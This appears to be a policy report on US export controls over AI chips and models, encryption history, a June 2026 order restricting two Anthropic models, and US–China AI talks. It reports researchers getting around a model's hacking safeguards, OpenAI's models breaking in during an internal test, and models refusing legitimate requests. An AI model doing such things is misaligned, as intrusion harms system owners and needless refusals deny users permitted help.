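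BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule always covered data centres in which a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it urges companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims about earlier deployments contestable. Companies that had read the 2009 and 2014 opinions had good reason to think renting was legal.

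BIS (2026) described the rule in its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. That is a poor start for a rule that depends on BIS to grant licences and investigate breaches. Courts may not settle the legal question soon, because the 2018 export control law exempts BIS from much of the usual judicial review.

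### Smuggling

Smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a permitted country and lie about who will use them. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. The servers had gone on to Malaysia and probably contained Nvidia chips. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Its members had replaced Nvidia's labels with an invented company's.

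Court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the total, but even 10,000 chips would be enough for 13 clusters at the new rental threshold.

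The most prominent case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that US authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. Scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign briefly in November 2026. Renting and smuggling are hard to police separately because a company with a legitimate rental business has a reason to import thousands of chips, and an inspector would have to count them on site to notice that some were missing.

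Malaysia may make this easier. Its trade minister announced in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A centre that reported 10,000 chips but used only enough electricity for 5,000 could then be asked to explain the difference.

### How far the controls have slowed China

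Before a 2026 summit in Beijing, McGuire estimated in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese AI was eight months behind American AI. McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in Biden's National Security Council, also estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

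The 2% covers only what China makes for itself. It leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies have bought legally, smuggled or rented, so their real disadvantage is smaller. Leaks matter so much because China's own production is so small that getting another 2% from abroad would double Chinese companies' supply.

A gap of eight months is surprisingly short for a country that makes so few of its own chips. Foreign chips are one reason, and distillation of American models is another. McGuire argues that the United States could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months by closing the loopholes, and notes that Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called the controls their biggest constraint. Their statements are good evidence that the controls hurt, although people who want a restriction lifted may exaggerate the harm. The forecast of 18 to 24 months is weaker, because McGuire offers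 no calculation for it. If Chinese developers have kept up partly by using their chips more efficiently, closing the loopholes would gain less time than McGuire expects.

The main objection is that the controls push China to replace American technology. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, but the mechanism is plausible. Companies developing CFC substitutes worked fastest once they knew the CFC market was closing for good. The export controls likewise gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought better foreign products. According to a Reuters investigation from December 2025, a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

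China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and would have pursued self-sufficiency even without export controls. Controls on chips encourage it to replace imported chips with its own, but controls on chipmaking machines slow that substitution. A production share of 2% suggests that they have done so so far. The two effects work over different timescales, so the controls may well widen the American lead for some years and narrow it later.

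Washington has weakened its case by changing its policy. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of some advanced chips to China case by case. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could be up to half of those to American customers, and an independent laboratory had to test each one, according to the Federal Register (2026). Sales on that scale would help Chinese developers a good deal but would not keep China dependent on Nvidia, because Beijing has seen how quickly Washington can withdraw permission.

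Critics also argue that the controls use up bargaining power. The threat of sanctions in 2015 worked because China could avoid them by restraining its hackers, whereas the US has not tied relief from the chip controls to any particular change in behaviour. McGuire replies that the American lead is itself the source of bargaining power, because China would want limits on American AI if it were falling further behind, and would keep to a deal for fear that the US would use its superior models to detect cheating.

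Coe and Vaynman's model supports part of this. In the earlier invented example, a deal held if the monitoring side had at least a 10.5% chance of detecting cheating in each period. If a longer American lead cuts the chance that one period of cheating succeeds from 0.1 to 0.05, the necessary detection rate falls to about 2%. But that rate also depends on how much the two sides gain by cooperating. If that gain shrinks from 2 to 0.5, for instance because Washington won't relax its controls in return, the necessary rate rises to about 24%. A longer lead makes cheating less tempting for China, but it also gives the United States less reason to offer China anything for its restraint.

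## Export bans on software: encryption and the 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Customs officers can find a crate of chips, but they have little chance of stopping a program sent over the internet. The United States still tried for more than two decades to limit exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In June 2026 it used export law against two AI models that foreigners could use over the internet but could not copy.

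### The limits on encryption

Until the 1970s, hardly anyone outside government used encryption. Then academic researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and computer networks gave banks and other businesses a reason to want encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing the ability to read them. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how the agency tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research and warned an engineering society that a conference on the subject would break arms export rules. After Congress held hearings, the NSA began talking to universities in 1979, and they agreed on a limited security review of new research.

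Companies that wanted to sell encryption abroad faced stricter rules. The government classed it as a munition, so they needed a State Department licence, as they would for a missile. From 1992 they could get quick approval for mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, and an attacker who tries them one by one finds the right one, on average, about halfway through. The average search therefore takes

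T = 2ᵏ⁻¹ / r

where r is the number of keys the attacker can try per second. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed the average search times are:

| Key length | Average time to find the key |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 4.6 days |
| 128 bits | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

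Key length was a convenient limit because each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and officials can read the length from a product's design. But the permitted keys gave less protection every year as computers got faster. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used idle computers to break a message from the 40-bit export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. At the end of 1996 the government moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. It also allowed exports with 56-bit keys, but only by companies that promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys.

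### PGP and the court cases

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted e-mail with keys far longer than the export limit. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

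Meanwhile MIT Press had published PGP's code as a book. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so anyone could legally send one abroad, where the recipient could scan the pages and run the program. Volunteers in Europe did this with a later version in 1997. In 1994 the State Department had already allowed exports of a textbook containing encryption code while refusing to allow exports of a disk with the same code.

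This raised the question of whether the government may require a licence to publish a text because a computer can run it. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after officials told him he needed a licence to publish it. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals court panel agreed and held that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. In April 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, but it sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the controls.

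The claim that "code is speech" therefore has a legal basis, but no final judgment established that the government may not restrict encryption exports. The rulings' main effect was probably to make the controls risky to defend in court.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell mass-market encryption with keys of any length to customers in most countries after a one-time review. Programmers could post encryption source code publicly if they notified the government. Sales to a few countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained illegal.

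### Why the controls failed, and what they delayed

Researchers had published the main methods of strong encryption in the 1970s, and a competent programmer anywhere could turn a published description into a working product. PGP soon adopted a cipher designed in Switzerland. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the dispute, concludes that the controls were already becoming less effective in the early 1990s.

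The government also lost the cooperation of the companies it was regulating. Vermeer thinks the early consensus on security review collapsed partly because officials stopped consulting companies just as commerce was moving online. In 1993 the government offered a compromise called the Clipper chip, which provided strong encryption but let the authorities obtain the keys, and hardly anyone bought it. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

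By Vermeer's account, the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but determined users, probably the people the NSA worried about most, could still get it. Ordinary users went without, including many in the United States, where strong encryption was legal, because companies often didn't want to make a separate version for export. The NSA may have gained several years of easier access to everyday communications, but nobody outside the government can say how valuable that was, so the harms are much better documented than the benefits.

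The controls also weakened security, and this effect lasted long after they ended. Engineers had built weak "export-grade" settings into technical standards so that American and foreign products could work together. In 2015, 15 years after the rules changed, researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites use these settings. In 2023, researchers found vulnerabilities linked to the same practice in TETRA, a radio standard that emergency services use. Vermeer also cites evidence that American software companies lost sales to competitors in countries without such limits.

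### The 2025 rule on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited chip exports and introduced the first US export control on model weights, under a new category, ECCN 4E091. It would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. About 8,000 H100 chips could perform that many operations in a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

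The rule contained large exemptions, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could send controlled weights to most destinations without a licence, but not to countries under an arms embargo. They would have had to meet strict security conditions to store the most advanced weights abroad. Open weights, which anyone can download, were exempt regardless of training compute, as were closed models less powerful than the best open one.

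These last two exemptions made sense, because requiring an export license for a file that anyone can download achieves nothing. But they also meant that any developer, including a Chinese company, could free every weaker closed model from the American controls by publishing a more powerful open model.

The compute threshold would also have become more permissive as technology improved, whereas the limit on encryption keys had become harsher for users. If computing needs halved every year, as in the earlier chip example, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ two years later, and its developer would no longer need a licence.

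None of this was tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule formally remained in the regulations until November 2026, although some accounts describe it as rescinded in 2025 because of this instruction. BIS then removed it, including the weights category, when it issued its new rule on rented chips (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The category for model weights was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, when the Commerce Department decided to restrict two of Anthropic's models, but the department relied on other powers.

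### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software against attack.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic said that the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the software flaws the model had found were minor and already known.

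At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

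Anthropic and the government continued to talk almost daily. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Fable 5 stayed under the ban, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

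Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Fable 5 was back online on 1 July. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

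Accounts differ on whether the withdrawal covered Mythos 5. In July S&P Global (2026) described the restriction as only "partially" reversed. But Lutnick named both models in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and said that neither needed a licence any longer. In August five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) called the withdrawal a "full lifting". The confusion probably arose because most people still could not use Mythos 5. Anthropic had never offered it to the general public, and after the order ended the company continued to consult the government about which partners to add.

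### How serious was the weakness?

Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same.

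Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other developers can repeat the tests on their own models. The results are good evidence that the behaviour in the report was not unusually dangerous. They cannot show how much more someone might have done by exploiting the same weakness, and that possibility would be a better reason for alarm. Anthropic responds that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, and that nobody had found a way to get Fable 5 to perform a wide range of hacking tasks.

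The government has published nothing that would settle the matter. Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

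Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also rejects harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes the model somewhat less useful.

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. This does not prove that officials acted out of hostility, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

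### Is an answer to a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. These letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and that public rules often followed. Lutnick's letter was new in that it covered every foreign national in the world.

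Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

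Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave some factual basis to the worry about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using that provision against people of every nationality. A Chinese agent might open an account in France, as the government could reply, but might equally borrow an American's account, so this argument does not naturally lead to a rule based on nationality.

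In a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. Kessler replied to the House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments. The reply explains the procedure for the letter but does not clearly answer the question about the 2018 law.

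Both grounds depend on whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. Sending an item out of the country is an export. So is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which the regulations call a "deemed export". An engineer in California who gives controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague has, in law, exported them to China, unless the colleague is a US citizen or permanent resident.

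A user of Fable 5 sends a question to a data centre and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay there. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch". BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Its opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion. The House of Representatives' vote for the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 also supports it, since a new law would be unnecessary if BIS already had the power to regulate remote access.

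The answer may depend on what exactly the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

| What is controlled | Legal basis | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Clearest, because the weights are the technology itself | Keeps foreign employees away from the weights but does not affect ordinary users |
| Certain answers | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Targets the danger, but someone has to decide which answers count and filter them |
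| All access to the model | Doubtful, because remote use may not be an export | Affects every foreign user |

Controlling the models' answers would avoid the problem of what counts as a release, because a user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items they would help to develop. An answer is also only potential information until someone requests it.

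According to *Harvard Law Review*, the government will probably defend a ban on all access by pointing to distillation, which may let users gradually acquire the technology. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers have copied abilities from its models this way.

*Harvard Law Review* replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that people can barely read. With effort, a skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source. Yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. If this more direct kind of copying does not count, the chance that someone will distil a model should not count either.

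The comparison works for foreigners inside the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. A better reply for users abroad is that no part of the model crosses the border. Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so the risk of it might justify limits on customers who send questions in bulk, but it is a poor reason to cut off someone who asks ten questions a day.

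The Treasury's sanctions powers would have been no easier to use. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but the law behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify. This resembles the free-speech argument over encryption. The government would also have had to adapt sanctions designed for foreign adversaries to a ban that included citizens of allied countries.

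### No ruling and no statute

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order. It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. As in Bernstein's case, the government changed course before the courts settled the matter, so the Commerce Department could try the same theory again.

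The main federal framework for new models is still Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. Under it, developers can choose to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked in July whether the government could compel a developer to take part, Kessler responded with an implied threat, saying that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

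OpenAI had already restricted a new model without receiving an export order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Anthropic has since promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. These arrangements can be more precise than an export ban, but outsiders cannot easily see what the government asked for or whether it treats competitors alike.

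The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objects that the settlement left no published standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. It fears that companies will share less about weaknesses in their models if disclosure can lead to a recall. This is a serious drawback for a safety measure, because the government learned of the weakness in this case from a company that tested the model and reported the result.

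The five senators, all Democrats, asked in August for a law with public standards, advance notice and a way to appeal. Anthropic also wants a law that lets the government block unsafe models. The Remote Access Security Act, which is still not law, could affect how BIS interprets its authority over access to AI models, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. But even with clear power to control remote access, BIS would need to determine which models are dangerous enough to restrict.

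### What an export ban on a model can reach

The June order took effect far faster than the controls on encryption did. Anthropic could switch off both models within hours because people used them through servers that the company and its cloud partners controlled. The government did not need inspectors to confirm compliance, because any customer could see that the models were unavailable.

The same speed made the order indiscriminate. It cut off Americans, whom it was not meant to affect, and organisations that were using Mythos 5 to protect their systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it. Rozenshtein pointed out that the ban on foreign staff also threatened to exclude some of the researchers who might have helped to fix the weakness. Better identity checks would let a company obey such an order without shutting out its American customers,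 but nationality would still be a poor guide to how someone intends to use a model.

The approved list of 26 June suited the danger better. Known organisations that run or defend important systems got the stronger hacking tool, and their foreign employees could use it too. Such a list can lead to favouritism, since the government chooses who gets the best tools, but it can also give defenders time to repair software before attackers have a similar model.

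Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall or disable their copies, even if ordered to. The developer could stop hosting the file, but others could go on sharing it, as people did with PGP. Users can also retrain an open model to weaken its safeguards, whereas Anthropic could add a new filter to Fable 5 for everyone at once.

To keep a dangerous capability out of open models, the government would have to act before anyone published the weights. That would raise the constitutional question from the encryption cases again, and the answer would be less certain. The courts protected source code partly because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A file of weights contains billions of numbers that nobody can read the way programmers read source code, so a court might treat it more like a machine than a text.

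American export law is even less able to restrict models that foreign companies develop and run themselves. Kimi K2.7 was already an adequate substitute for Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report, so withdrawing Fable 5 did not make those tasks much harder for a foreign intelligence service. But if Anthropic is right that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, keeping it from a rival could be useful until the rival has a similar model.

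That could take longer than it did with encryption. Foreign programmers could write a strong cipher from a published paper, but a frontier model also needs large numbers of chips, which the United States restricts separately. Still, the best Chinese models are only months behind, so a ban on access to a hosted model may gain only months of delay, and it achieves little if defenders lose the model for the same period.

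Foreign customers may also switch to other suppliers if they expect sudden bans. The senators noted that the share price of a Chinese AI developer under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June order, though the rise shows at most what investors expected. They also cited a company that used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, which had happened during an internal OpenAI test, because American models kept refusing to help. Safeguards rather than export controls caused those refusals, but the case shows that a substitute was available. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

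Customers who leave would also weaken later bans, because the government can cut off only people who still depend on American models. The United States could lengthen the delay by protecting its developers' weights from theft and limiting distillation. But it would need the Chinese government's agreement to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model with the same dangerous capability.

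## US–China talks and commitments on AI, 2024 to 2026

China and the United States first held official talks on AI in May 2024, two years before the order on Anthropic's models. By the end of November 2026, these contacts had produced a statement about nuclear weapons, a plan for regular talks, a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, and an understanding about military decisions. Neither government has published the terms of that understanding. All four are political commitments, and none limits what either country may build.

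### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. The Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026).

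China's account is more polite but consistent with this. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying Radio China, reported a constructive exchange about risks and global rules, at which China also protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. Only the American accounts suggest that the protest crowded out other subjects, and they differ on the US team's expertise. McGuire, who worked on this policy under Biden, recalls a team of leading technical experts, whereas the Asia Society describes generalists and says technical expertise was "sorely lacking". Neither side made any commitments at the meeting.

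In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement does not limit what machines may do before that decision. Software could still detect an apparent attack, rank the possible responses and recommend one to a president with a few minutes to choose.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that each government already wanted humans in control, whatever the other did, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the statement. If so, the statement needed no verification, because neither side had a reason to break it. It also changed little, except that each government can now quote it to the other.

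The Geneva talks lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

### The Beijing summit and its "protocol"

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander consider the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart talks. Anthropic included no Chinese institution in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, and refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. China therefore had to deal with a hacking tool that its experts could not examine.

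Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments, as The Standard reported from Hong Kong. The official Chinese announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina.

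The two accounts also differed in status. Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington issued no parallel document, according to the Asia Society. Only the Americans, however, had stated an aim for the dialogue. Beijing's silence about non-state actors need not mean that it disagreed, because SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs.

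But a rule to keep powerful models from such groups would burden China much more than the United States. Chinese developers release almost all their models openly, so anyone can download them, while the leading American models run on company servers. MacCarthy and Schonander expect that China would see pressure over open models as a way to hold back its industry. Such pressure would also conflict with American policy, since the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encourages open models.

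Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. In July a dispute over Chinese models and possible American sanctions threatened to derail them, according to Pakistan Today's *US-China AI dispute threatens safety dialogue* (2026). According to a summary in Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. American commentators say much the same about Beijing's motives.

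### A dialogue and an incident channel

On Sunday 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials and kept chip controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that week, China's commerce ministry called this exchange the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026), so the Geneva meeting evidently belongs to a different series. AI and tariffs are now negotiated in the same talks, which makes it easier for Beijing to bring up chips.

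Trump and Xi ended a three-day summit in Washington on 26 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese statement contained the same two items, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments' accounts match more closely than those of any other meeting since Lima. Neither mentions the protocol on non-state actors.

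The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", a term the White House uses for AI in general. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry still called it artificial intelligence, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The ministry added that the United Nations should remain the main channel for global rules.

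The more important difference was over limits on AI. Before the Beijing summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Trump told reporters in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology to a country that was behind.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a fuller agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese news site United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether that meeting took place. According to the same report,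 the deadline set in September was the fourth quarter rather than November, so a December meeting would still be on time.

### Military decisions and "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

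The first promise would cover every strike, but under the second a commander could approve an offensive in the morning and leave drones to choose their own targets for the rest of the day. The second fits American policy better. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

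The Chinese account is broader and less specific. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, 2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's report mentions no limits on military systems. Bessent's description is therefore the only evidence that China accepted a rule about military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

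Trump told reporters that the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he did not name any. The American rule on rented computing power took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. On 1 December China's commerce ministry complained that this rule and American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups departed from the presidents' "important consensus", according to United Daily News.

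### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

Some commentators have likened the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which used teleprinters rather than telephones. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link for use "in time of emergency", and by the end of August they had it running over a cable. They chose written messages, each in the sender's own language, because a leader can misunderstand speech or answer it too quickly. Operators sent test messages every hour.

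The memorandum did not define an emergency, and did not need to, because a president would recognize one. The hotline's first serious use came in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were on their way to help. Soviet forces in the area could watch the aircraft and confirm this.

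The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 set rules of conduct for American and Soviet warships and aircraft, which had been shadowing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. It required captains to keep clear of the ships they were watching and to signal their intentions in agreed codes. It forbade them to aim guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks, or to shine searchlights at the bridge. The navies exchanged complaints through their attachés, and their officers met every year to review the incidents.

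This agreement worked without inspectors or limits on the number of ships. Captains could see and photograph breaches, and neither navy wanted to lose a ship to reckless conduct. Dangerous encounters became rarer but did not stop. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over rights of passage that the agreement had not settled.

The American and Chinese militaries have had similar, non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014. Officers from both sides reviewed the rules in Shanghai while the presidents were in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The two countries have a poorer record with hotlines. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese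 balloon.

### What an AI incident channel would have to define

Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The hotline is a poor guide to these questions because an AI incident may begin inside a company, and the government may find out late.

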